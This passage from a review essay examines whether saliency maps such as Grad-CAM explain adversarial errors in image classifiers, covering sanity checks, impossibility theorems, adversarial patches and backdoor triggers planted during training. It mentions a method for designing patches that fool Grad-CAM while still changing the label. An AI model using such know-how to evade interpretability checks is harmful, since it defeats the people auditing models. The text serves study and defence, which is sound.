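| Every pixel | Grad-CAM | Breaks up | Covers roughly the region that the true label's map covered before |

The magician comparison fits the few-pixel attack fairly well, but not the all-pixel attack. In the all-pixel attack, the Grad-CAM map for the predicted label highlights the same part of the picture before and after, even though the label changes. Kotyan and Vargas conclude that this attack leaves the region of interest unchanged and alters the activity inside the network.

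They nevertheless treat both attacks as support for conflicting saliency. If the hypothesis is supported whether a map moves towards the altered pixels, moves away from them or stays in place, it is hard to say what result would count against it.

All of these results are example pictures. Kotyan and Vargas did not measure how far the maps moved or count how many images showed each pattern. Their saliency maps used guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network. Its reliability is disputed because critics have found that its maps mostly reproduce the image, whatever the label. The Grad-CAM results do not have this problem.

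The break-up of the true label's Grad-CAM map may still be less informative than it seems. In a ResNet, a label's usual Grad-CAM map adds up to its logit, apart from a constant, before the method removes negative values. An attack that lowers the logit must therefore weaken the map somewhere, so the weakening itself adds no information beyond the lower logit, though its location does.

### Subtracting one label's map from another's

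A network gives the wrong label when that label's logit exceeds the true label's, so the explanation should concern the difference between them. Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, derive a direct link between this difference and the attack. Let $z_i$ be the true label's logit and $z_j$ another label's. If the network is close to linear near the image, a small perturbation $e$ makes label $j$ overtake label $i$ when

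$$e \cdot (\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_i) > z_i - z_j$$

The right side is the true label's lead, and the left side is how much of that lead the perturbation removes. For a perturbation of a given total size, the left side is largest when $e$ points in the direction $\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_i$. This is label $j$'s gradient map minus label $i$'s, so the two maps together determine the direction of the smallest attack.

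Mangla and colleagues tested a simpler method that uses only the true label's gradient. They moved every pixel value against the sign of that gradient, and accuracy fell for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

This is the best theoretical argument that the maps have something to do with the attack. But a heat map omits much of the information needed to construct the attack. The attack depends on whether each colour value is raised or lowered, while a heat map usually shows one brightness for the whole pixel. The attack may also get most of its effect from many weak changes outside the brightest region.

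Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, used subtraction to improve guided backpropagation. They accept that its maps for two labels highlight almost the same pixels, but argue that the values differ in strength. On photographs with several kinds of object, the average strength of two labels' maps differed by up to 80% of the larger average. Rescaling each map for display hides this difference. Their version scales each colour channel so that its values add up to one, subtracts one label's map from the other's and keeps only the positive part.

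The scaling step removes the measured difference in averages. Only differences in how the two maps distribute their values over the pixels can remain, so the 80% figure doesn't show that the enhanced maps are informative.

Their examples are more persuasive. They used three kinds of attack on ImageNet photographs to try to fool VGG16, an older convolutional network. The enhanced maps changed after the attacks, while the other methods' maps looked the same. Those other methods included ordinary guided backpropagation, whose maps Kotyan and Vargas saw spread out on CIFAR-10. For a photograph of a sheepdog, the enhanced maps marked the head when the network was right, and the background and parts of the body when it was wrong. For a vulture, the map stayed on the head when attacks failed, but moved to the wings when one succeeded and the network labeled the bird a "kite" (another bird of prey).

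Comparing failed and successful attacks is a good idea because both change the image, but only the successful ones change the network's answer. But subtraction can produce the same pattern by itself. Suppose the method subtracts the "kite" map from the "vulture" map when the network answers "vulture", and does the reverse when it answers "kite". The enhanced picture would then highlight different pixels when the answer changed, even if neither of the original maps had changed.

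Gu and Tresp also ran a test that does not depend on how the maps look. They altered the pixels that each method ranked highest in the attacked images, and the network recovered more of its accuracy when the pixels came from the enhanced maps than when they came from the others. The errors therefore depended on pixels that the enhanced maps highlighted. The test does not show why those pixels favoured the wrong label.

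### Taking the perturbation apart

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the effect of the perturbation itself. They divided each attacked image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels and removed the perturbation from one square at a time. For each square they recorded how much the true label's logit recovered ($d_0$) and how much the wrong label's logit fell ($d_t$), and compared the two:

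$$r = \log_2\left(\frac{d_t}{d_0}\right)$$

If $r$ is above 1, the changes in that square promoted the wrong label more than twice as strongly as they suppressed the true one. If $r$ is below −1, suppression was more than twice as strong as promotion. Between −1 and 1, the changes did both, and neither effect was more than twice as strong as the other.

One of Xu and colleagues' photographs contains both a hamster and a cup, and the attack changes the label from "hamster" to "cup". The changes on the hamster mainly suppress "hamster", and those on the cup mainly promote "cup". This explanation is easy to follow because both objects are in the picture. Another attack changes "Japanese spaniel" to "bullfrog". The researchers describe the squares that promote "bullfrog" as lying "at the face of bullfrog", although the photograph shows a spaniel. The map shows only where those squares are, and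 the frog's face is the researchers' interpretation.

They also measured how well perturbations and class-activation maps overlap, using 5,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet and four attacks. Their score is the size of the perturbation within the brightest 30% of the map divided by the size of the whole perturbation, where size is the square root of the summed squared changes. They treat a score near 0 as a sign that the map cannot explain the perturbation. This makes the scores look better than they are, because a perturbation of equal strength everywhere would score $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55, without any relation to the map. An attack designed to concentrate its changes in a few regions scored highest, and one that changes every pixel scored lowest.

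Two further experiments restricted where the attack could act. In the first, Xu and colleagues reran the attacks on only the squares whose removal had mattered most. For an attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change, the number of altered values in a ResNet's input fell from 268,117 to 21,103, about 8% of the original number. The total size of the perturbation rose only from 0.697 to 0.727, and every attack still succeeded. Most of the original changes were therefore unnecessary. But Xu and colleagues had chosen these squares using the removal test, not an attention map.

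The second experiment did use a map, to confine an attack to the region that best supported the true label. The confined attack needed much larger changes. In the example they show, which turns "flatworm" into "knot", the strongest change in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2. They explain that the unconfined attack had promoted "knot" in a different part of the image. If this is typical, someone looking only at the true label's map would miss much of what an attack does.

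Xu and colleagues also examined single units in a network that respond to things people can name. In an attack that changed "airliner" to "seashore", units for aeroplanes responded less and units for beaches responded more. A unit for blue responded to both versions, which makes sense because sky and sea are both blue. When the researchers switched off ten sensitive units, accuracy under a ten-step attack rose from 41.7% to 60.1%, while switching off ten random units did not help. Under a 100-step attack, accuracy with the sensitive units off was only 33.6%, still about twice the unaltered network's 15.7%. This experiment is better evidence about causes than a heat map because the researchers changed part of the network and measured the result.

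### From a changed map to a cause

An attack does not have to work by changing any label's saliency map. In the invented linear scorer from the account of small perturbations, the gradient for each pixel is its fixed weight, whatever the image. Tiny changes to the image greatly raised the label's odds, but its saliency map would have stayed the same. Real networks are not linear, and their maps do change.

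Maps can also change without an attack. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) compares Grad-CAM maps for four images as the perturbation grows. The bright regions began to shift at an adversarial perturbation of 0.20, but random noise also moved them, and that shift was clear from a standard deviation of 0.15. These shifts were judged by eye on very few images, but if random noise also moves the map, the movement alone cannot show how an attack works. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks can change while the prediction stays the same and the logits barely move.

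Even when an attack causes both the error and the change in the map, the brightest part of the map may not show where the attack was. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that hides a nearly invisible patch in a photograph. Since nothing else in the image differs, the patch must be responsible for the error. Grad-CAM's brightest point lay outside the patch in 53.7% of attacked images on ResNet-50 and in more than 70% on each of the other networks. Unlike most comparisons of this kind, this one was measured, but only for the single brightest point, and the rest of the bright region may still have covered the patch.

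Defenders of conflicting saliency could reply that an attack may draw the network's attention away from whatever causes the error, as a magician draws the audience's eyes to the wrong hand. That would save the hypothesis, but the map would then show the distraction, and readers would still have to find the cause of the error themselves.

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, reasoned that if a map reliably explains a decision, an attack should mainly change the regions it marks. They tested this on a network that looks for lung nodules in chest X-rays. Grad-CAM marked the high-contrast edges of a nodule, which seems a sensible region to examine, but the perturbation that changed the network's output did not overlap it. They show this for one X-ray and do not measure the overlap.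 The test is also a little too strict, because an attack may add support for the wrong label where the original label had none, as the flatworm example suggests.

Recent papers still use such maps mainly as illustrations. *STROKE* (2026) covers about 2% of a photograph with thin marks and shows several examples in which the Grad-CAM region then moves off the object. Each pair of maps compares the original prediction with the new one, so the change of label could explain part of the move. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) draws the map for the attacker's target label and states that the map does not "establish causal contribution". Grad-CAM highlights regions that support the target label even when the attack fails, so a highlighted region alone does not explain an error.

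### Detecting an attack

A change in the maps can reveal an attack without explaining how it works. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) blanks out each pixel in turn and records how much the predicted label's probability drops. These drops usually vary more from pixel to pixel in attacked images, so the detector flags an image if the gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles is too large.

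This detector does not use the positions of the high scores, so randomly shuffling the map's values would not change the result. It can therefore work well even if the map marks the wrong places. Yang and colleagues suspect that attacks tend to leave images close to the boundary between two labels, where small changes have large effects. Consistent with this, the simple detector does poorly when an attack makes the network highly confident, so the full version adds scores from neurons in the middle layers.

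*SoK* (2022), a review of explanation methods in computer security, also detects attacks from the spread of the scores. It uses two opposite rules, one flagging images whose spread is above 0.011 and the other flagging images whose spread is below 0.75. Either rule may be useful where it was tuned, but "more spread" cannot describe what attacks do in general.

In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) do use the positions of the scores. They black out the pixels with the highest scores and check whether the label changes. It tends to change for attacked images, especially when the attack is a patch or sticker, and to stay the same for clean ones. This comes closer to an explanation because it tests whether the marked pixels matter. But the label of a perturbed image often changes easily, and the method counts any change,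 not only a return to the correct label. The result would show that the map had found the cause only if blacking out the same number of random pixels changed the label much less often.

In *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025), Chang, Sun and colleagues try to name the cause as well as detect the attack. They combine Grad-CAM with two measures of how well an image matches a phrase, such as a description of an aeroplane's wings and body in the sky. The phrase makes the explanation more specific than a heat map alone, but a person or an existing caption has to provide it.

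### Training with salient regions

If maps show where a network is vulnerable, they should also help to train a more robust one. Mangla and colleagues use them to make substitute perturbations for adversarial training, and report that this makes networks more robust and that finer maps help more. Their method also works with boxes or outlines that people drew around the objects. Those drawings contain no information about what the network responded to, so the benefit does not depend on a faithful map of the network.

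Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, use the regions to decide where not to perturb. During adversarial training, they leave unaltered the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for half of the total gradient. The network can then learn fragile but useful patterns on the object, which ordinary adversarial training would discourage. They report that the network is more accurate on clean images and stays robust.

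An earlier method, PART, does nearly the opposite. It uses class-activation maps to find the important regions and reduces the perturbation everywhere else, so the strongest changes fall on the object. Redgrave and Czajka call the two strategies "antithetical", but they also count PART among the leading methods for the same problem. If protecting the marked regions and attacking them can both improve training, better results from either method are weak evidence that the maps found the cause of the errors.

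## The view that the maps do not give the cause of an error

Critics of attention maps think the maps would explain little even if every attack moved them. Suppose a network labels an attacked photograph of a vulture "kite", and someone offers a heat map as the explanation. The error depends on the label, the network and the image, so the map must depend on all three to explain it. Researchers have tested for each kind of dependence and found popular maps that lack it. Critics also make a mathematical argument that two networks can react to a pixel in opposite ways and still get the same map.

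### The husky and the flute

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, gives the best-known example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She prints a photograph of a dog beside two attention maps, one presented as the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. A reader who saw only the husky map would probably accept it as the reason for the answer. Rudin argues that a map can correctly show which pixels matter and still leave out so much that nobody could learn from it why the answer was a dog and not an instrument.

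Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, measured how common this is across two standard photograph collections and two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each photograph, they correlated the map for the network's highest-confidence label with the map for its lowest-confidence label. A correlation of 1 means that the maps have the same pattern, and 0 means that the patterns are unrelated.

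| Kind of map | How it is made | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative signals discarded at every layer | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients averaged on the way from a blank image to the real one, times the difference in pixel values | 0.516 |
| Gradient | How strongly the label's score reacts to each pixel | 0.461 |
| Grad-CAM | A late layer's activity, weighted by its importance for the label | 0.013 |
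| Occlusion | The drop in the score when a square covers the pixel | −0.099 |
| RISE | Random masks, averaged with more weight on those that leave the score high | −0.239 |

Rudin's example therefore describes guided backpropagation well but Grad-CAM poorly. Plain gradient maps fall in between. The maps for the two labels have a correlation of 0.46, so one accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other.

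The comparison is an easy one, though, with "cat" set against "bed" in one of the photographs. For an adversarial error, the interesting comparison is between the wrong label and the true one, which can be as close as "kite" and "vulture". The network presumably uses many of the same features to recognize two birds of prey, so their Grad-CAM maps are probably more alike than a correlation of 0.013 suggests. Li and colleagues also point out that a low correlation is only a minimum requirement, since two maps can differ and both be wrong.

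Gu and Tresp's enhanced maps show only the difference between two labels' guided maps. If the figure of 0.99 is typical, that difference comes from about 2% of the variation, though their test of altered pixels suggests it is still informative.

### Randomising what the network has learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on anything the network has learned. In one test they replaced the weights of a trained Inception V3 with random numbers, starting at the output and working back in 17 steps until no learned weights were left, and redrew the maps after each step. If a map stays the same after all the learned weights are gone, it cannot explain what the network had learned.

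In the other test they shuffled the labels of the training images, which were handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They then trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, because it has learned no real connection between images and labels. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

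| Kind of map | With random weights | With shuffled training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients; gradient times input | Looks much the same, but the signs are scrambled | The signs change, but the object's shape stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Does not change | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |

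Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

Integrated Gradients is harder to judge. After several steps of randomisation, its map still showed the outline of a bird. The map also ranked the pixels in much the same order as before if the comparison ignored signs, but with signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies a gradient by the image, so the image supplies the outline even when the gradient is noise, and someone looking at the map would not notice that the network's contribution had gone.

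The maps that failed look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. To explain the likeness, the researchers analysed a network with a single layer. It slides a three-by-three filter $w$ over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest to give a score $s$. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

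$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's response was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge some are 1 and others 0, so the gradient changes there and the edge shows up in the map. This happens with almost any filter, including a random one. Whether deeper networks produce edges for the same reason is a guess, as the researchers say. They also warn of confirmation bias, since the outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the label "bird" to anyone who already knows the label.

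Grad-CAM passed the test less clearly than it seems. On one of the measures, which compares the structure of two pictures, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the guided methods. This may mean little, because Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, and two smooth blobs can score as similar without having much in common. Guided Grad-CAM gives another reason for doubt. It multiplies the Grad-CAM map by another map, so if the Grad-CAM map had changed a lot, the product should have changed too, but the researchers saw no change in it.

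### Criticism of the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of the weight test depend on the images. One likely reason is that when a picture shows a single object on a plain background, there is little else for a map to mark, whether the weights are trained or random. The paper therefore uses pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain and guided backpropagation both marked the object the network had to name, and both gave a visibly different map for a random network. The paper concludes from this that the tests give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

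The criticism is good and weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it doesn't remove the problem with the husky and the flute. A network trained to name digits barely needs the shapes, so a guided map may mark the digit and leave out the shape, yet still look the same for the label "3" as for "7". Such a map would depend on the network but hardly on the label.

Passing the tests proves less than failing them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new kind of map and finds little similarity between the maps made before and after the weights are changed. It takes this as a sign that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". That does not follow, because a square of static generated from the network's weights would also pass, since new weights would produce new static. Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests only as a way to rule methods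 out.

### Grad-CAM maps that hardly depend on the image

An attack changes the image but not the network, so a map that explains the error has to depend on the image. The randomisation tests do not check this, and Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found Grad-CAM maps that would do badly on a test that did. They trained networks to recognise defects on silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut computer chips. Each image shows which chips on a wafer are faulty, and the nine labels describe the pattern of faults, such as a cluster in the centre or a ring around the edge.

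In a ResNet-18 with added attention modules, the Grad-CAM map was nearly the same for every wafer, with a blob filling the upper left corner whatever the defect's type or location. In a second network, DenseNet121, the blob was in a lower corner for most labels. Both networks were about 90% accurate when every label counts equally, so they must have used the defects. Yet the correlation between map and defect was close to zero in both (0.037 and 0.015).

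Such maps are usually printed over the image, which made the fault hard to see. The blob seemed to follow the pattern on the wafer because the wafer showed through it. The researchers noticed that the maps looked the same when they removed the wafer from the picture. They also checked for programming mistakes, such as by confirming that the gradients were not zero, and found none.

This result shows that the weight test can guarantee little. The blobs appear in different corners for the two networks, so someone who swapped one network for the other would see the map change and might conclude that Grad-CAM reflects what each network has learned. But if an attack made either network classify a "centre" wafer as an "edge ring", the map would probably look much the same as before.

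To test whether the networks or the maps were at fault, Jia and colleagues set pixels to zero, starting with the hottest on the map, and averaged the probability of the predicted label over the steps. A low average means that the hot pixels mattered to the prediction. For ResNet-18, the average was 0.486 with Grad-CAM and 0.091 with RISE. For DenseNet121, it was 0.544 with Grad-CAM and 0.130 with RISE. RISE therefore found pixels that mattered and that Grad-CAM had missed.

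The numbers depend on how pixels are removed. When the researchers blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, the ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM rose from third to first among the four combinations of network and map. The numbers also depend on the images. On photographs of manufactured objects, at 256 by 256 pixels and with networks pretrained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM did better than RISE for the same two network designs (0.413 against 0.886 for the ResNet-18, and 0.671 against 0.938 for DenseNet121).

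The wafer images were 64 by 64 pixels. At that size, the last layer of one of the other networks has two by two positions. The blobs tended to fill a quarter of the wafer, so the grids that produced them may have been about as coarse. A grid of four cells can't show the shape of a ring, but it could still highlight different cells for different wafers. The low resolution therefore explains the shape of the blobs better than it explains why they stayed in the same place.

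Grad-CAM works better on ordinary photographs, where Li and colleagues found that its hottest point lay on the labelled object about 75% of the time. A fixed blob could hardly do that across varied scenes. The fault is easy to miss, but there is a simple check. Before using a map to explain an error, one can draw the same network's maps for a few unrelated images, without overlaying them on the images, and see whether the maps differ.

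### Moving the map without changing the label

An attention map can change while the network's label stays the same, which one would not expect if the map showed why the network chose that label. According to *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026), Ghorbani and colleagues had shown by 2019 that a change too small to see can alter a map substantially without changing the network's answer. Others trained networks that gave normal answers with misleading maps, including Grad-CAM maps.

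Babadi and Karimipour extend the finding to CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Their maps show how well each patch of an image matches the name of an object. After an imperceptible change to an image of a bench, the map marked the background instead of the bench, but the model still classified the image as "bench".

On average, the maps changed less than they did in the examples. The researchers compared the most strongly marked patches in the two versions of each image, dividing the area marked in both by the area marked in either. The average overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.87 across three models and three photograph collections. Since the two regions are the same size, an overlap of 0.45 means that about 62% of the marked area stayed the same, and 0.87 means about 93%. So the maps moved a good deal on ImageNet photographs, where the overlap was lowest, and little on the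 collection where it was highest.

The kind of map may be part of the reason. CLIP chooses its label from one summary of the whole image, while these maps come from the separate patches, so the maps can differ from the summary. A Grad-CAM map is more closely connected to the label's score, so the CLIP figures may not hold for it.

A map can also move without being wrong. The network may have reached the same label by a different route and now depend on different pixels, in which case a faithful map should move. On ImageNet, the summary from which CLIP chooses its label changed noticeably for two of the three models, even though the label did not. A gradient map shows the slope of the score, which in a very uneven network can change sharply at a point while the score itself hardly changes. The map would be right both times.

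### Are the maps faithful when nobody has tampered with them?

Defenders of the maps can reply that these images are manipulated, and that a map may still be faithful on an ordinary photograph even if someone can manipulate it. Similarly, classifiers label most unaltered pictures correctly even though an attacker can make them mislabel almost any picture.

Li and colleagues give an example that supports this reply, in which Grad-CAM maps led them to a likely cause of an error. They looked for photographs that a network had labelled correctly and with confidence, although the map's hottest point lay outside the object. In some pictures labelled "person", that point was on a horse or a motorbike, which suggested that the network had learned to infer a rider from the horse or motorbike. They then found a photograph of a motorbike with nobody on it, which the network wrongly labelled "person"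 too.

These are a few chosen examples, and the explanation was convincing because of the second photograph. A person could also name the cause, because the network had responded to a whole motorbike. The reply is therefore strongest for natural adversarial images, which are unaltered and in which the misleading thing is often visible. It is weaker for perturbed images, where the pattern that changed the label may be too faint to describe.

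Perturbed images are usually made to change the label, without regard for the map. According to Babadi and Karimipour, ordinary attacks on the label did not shift CLIP's maps in the same way, even with much larger perturbations. A map of an ordinary perturbed image may therefore be as good as any other map from that network. But because the map and the label can change separately, a shift in the map does not establish why the label changed.

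### What the impossibility theorems prove

The arguments so far concern particular methods that failed particular tests, which leaves open whether a better method would pass them all. People often use these methods to find out how the network's output would change if one feature of the input, such as a pixel, changed by up to some amount $\delta$. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two properties that seem desirable make a method unreliable for this purpose.

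The first property is completeness. Some methods compare the image with a baseline, often a black image, and share out the difference in the network's score among the pixels. If $\Phi_j$ is the value the map gives to pixel $j$, $f$ the score, $x$ the image and $b$ the baseline, then

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - f(b)$$

The other property is linearity. If the network's score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then the map's value for each pixel must depend only on that pixel's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of revealing a feature over many combinations of other features.

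An invented example with a single pixel shows the difficulty. The pixel has a brightness of 0.8, and the baseline is black. Network A's score is 0 for black, rises steadily to 1 at a brightness of 0.8, and continues to rise beyond that. Network B's score also starts at 0, but it rises to 2 at 0.4 and then falls, passing through 1 at 0.8. Completeness requires the pixel's value to be $1 - 0 = 1$ in both networks. Yet brightening the pixel slightly raises the score in A and lowers it in B. The value depends on the whole range from black to 0.8, so it does not show how the score changes near 0.8, which was the question.

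The theorem makes this general. It has two assumptions. The baseline must lie, at least in part, outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. And the family of possible networks must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do. Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any value in the map, some network has both. Suppose a user now applies any rule at all to the map to decide between two local behaviours, such as "the score rises with this pixel" and "the score falls". Let sensitivity and specificity be the rule's worst rates of correct answers for the two cases. Then

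$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality, so the map has not improved on guessing.

This describes the worst case, and a trained network may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is not limited to unusual networks. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution, they prove that under certain conditions the attribution has the opposite sign to the true slope between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained networks on images of digits and clothing and on CIFAR-10, then used five methods to predict whether a pixel affected the score and which direction of change would raise it. On these images, all five methods performed close to chance.

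The image experiment is weaker evidence against the maps than it may seem, because each feature was a single pixel. One pixel usually has very little effect on a classifier, and people read heat maps by region. The theorem, however, also extends to groups of features.

More importantly, the theorem does not cover plain gradient maps, which are not complete in this sense. The same paper proves that a gradient map gives the right answer about a single pixel if the change is small enough. This partly supports gradient maps, but an attack can change every pixel at once, and the combined changes may go beyond the range in which the gradient is accurate. The theorem also does not cover Grad-CAM, which discards negative values and which the researchers did not test.

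Even for Integrated Gradients, the theorem leaves a case open. Someone who has both the attacked image and the original could use the original as the baseline. The values in the map would then add up exactly to the change in the score that the attack caused. If no pixel has moved by more than 4/255, the baseline also lies within 4/255 of the attacked image, so the theorem's first assumption fails for any question about changes at least that large. The theorem then gives no reason to expect the map to be wrong, though it may still be wrong about individual pixels. Usually, though, a person trying to explain an error doesn't have the original image.

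*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a different theorem, with a computer-checked proof. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on different features from a correlated group. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the result may well apply to images, although the worked cases are decision trees and a form of linear regression. The theorem is less relevant to adversarial errors than the paper's title suggests, because anyone explaining an error wants to know about one particular network, and it does not matter much if another network would rank the pixels differently.

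When a map can't answer a question reliably, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the network again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark. The test would detect a real response more than 90% of the time and never report a false one, provided that the network's output cannot change too steeply. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could test a whole photograph this way. Far fewer runs are enough if one has both the attacked image and its original, because one can undo the attack in one region at a time, as Xu and colleagues did, and see where the true label recovers.

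## Tests in which the cause of the error is known

Experimenters can check whether an attention map marks the cause of an error if they plant that cause themselves, for example by pasting a patch into a photograph or training a network to give a certain label whenever a small symbol appears. Randomisation tests have no known cause to compare the map with, and can only rule a method out.

### Patches pasted into a photograph

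A patch is the easiest case because it is the only change to the picture. *Vax-a-Net* (2020) shows a photograph of a great white shark with a patch designed to produce the label "wallaby". The Grad-CAM map for "wallaby" marked the patch, but the map for "great white shark" marked the shark, so the map for the true label alone would not have revealed the cause of the error.

*SentiNet* (2018) uses this behaviour as a defence, with Grad-CAM finding the part of the image that an attacker may have altered. Its developers tried to defeat it by adding noise to a finished patch, but they could not shrink the region that Grad-CAM marked without weakening the attack. They concluded that Grad-CAM captures something inherent in the region.

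*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) describes how to design a patch that both produces the wrong label and keeps the Grad-CAM map dark where the patch is. Designing a patch this way from the start is probably easier than hiding it from the map later. Grad-CAM's brightest point also missed the nearly invisible patches of *IAP* more than half the time. Grad-CAM can find many patches, but a person explaining an unfamiliar error doesn't know whether the attacker took the map into account.

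The maps are worse at locating altered pixels when these are scattered. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) describes an attack that changes about 200 pixels per image. The top tenth of the saliency map contained just over 23% of the altered pixels, more than the 10% expected by chance, but most lay outside it.

### Triggers planted during training

To plant a backdoor, also called a trojan, an experimenter adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and gives those images a chosen label. The network still learns its ordinary task, but it gives the chosen label whenever the trigger appears.

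In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) built 36 such networks from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half had one trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels a side, placed either in the bottom right corner or in a random position. The others had eight target labels, with triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape.

The researchers tested seven kinds of map on 100 ImageNet photographs. These included feature ablation, which changes fixed groups of pixels together, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's answers for altered copies of the image. They drew a box around the most strongly marked part of each map and calculated its overlap with the trigger, as a share of the area that the two cover together. Then they replaced the pixels in the box with those of the clean photograph and counted how often the correct label came back. They call this the recovering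 rate. Their scores for the 18 networks with a single trigger have these averages:

| Kind of map | Overlap with trigger | Correct label restored |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.46 | 74% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 82% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that six methods fail to highlight the triggers completely and that LIME can uncover the whole region. LIME's boxes restored the label most often, but many were much larger than the trigger. On several networks with eight target labels, they restored it every time even though the overlap was only 0.17 or 0.18. A box that contains the whole trigger and has an overlap of 0.17 has about six times the trigger's area. For a 20-by-20-pixel trigger, that is less than 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, so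 LIME's location was rough but useful.

Grad-CAM restored the label in 88% of cases on ResNet-50, where its region usually covered the whole trigger, but in fewer than 40% on VGG-16, where it marked only a small part. With the largest triggers, occlusion's boxes restored the label in 45% to 92% of cases when the trigger was in the corner and in 9% to 55% when it was in a random place. Lin and colleagues explain that the covering square moves in fixed steps, which may not line up with the trigger.

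The results don't include a comparison with boxes of the same size in random places. This matters little for the smallest triggers, because a random box of 50 by 50 pixels would contain a trigger of 20 by 20 in the middle of the picture only about 3% of the time. A failure to restore the label is harder to interpret, because a map can fail the test even when it highlights the right place. In one AlexNet example, the box covered nearly all of the trigger, but the uncovered part was enough to keep the wrong label.

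Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that the earlier design does not guarantee that the trigger alone changes the prediction. Their benchmark also restores clean pixels, but in the order the map ranks them rather than within a box, so a map can get credit for finding part of a trigger. They prefer clean pixels to the usual black or noisy ones, which produce images unlike those the network was trained on.

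### Doing better than an edge detector

A map may mark a trigger only because the trigger has sharp outlines. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, checked for this by also testing an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. They planted patch triggers of 64 by 64 pixels in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. One of these, a smiley face, made the ResNet-50 label pictures "bullfrog" with a success rate of 95.8%.

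The researchers applied 16 methods to 100 pictures that contained a trigger, and correlated each map with a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Only occlusion consistently did better than the edge detector. Five other methods, including the gradient and LIME, were modestly better on average. The remaining ten, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, were not. The methods they name include Guided Grad-CAM but not Grad-CAM.

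The edge detector is a good baseline, and few earlier tests had one. But correlation with the mask can underrate a faithful map, because a network may respond to only part of a trigger. If it responds only to the eyes of the smiley face, and these fill a quarter of the patch, a map that marks exactly the eyes is perfectly faithful but has a correlation of only 0.48. The low scores therefore exaggerate the failure somewhat. They also don't support a firm ranking of the methods, since occlusion came first here but near the bottom in Lin and colleagues' averages.

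### Signals that nobody has mentioned

In all these tests the experimenters knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user does not know. They studied spurious signals, which predict a label in the training images but have no connection with the task. An example is a hospital's tag on an X-ray when the network's task is to judge the age of a bone.

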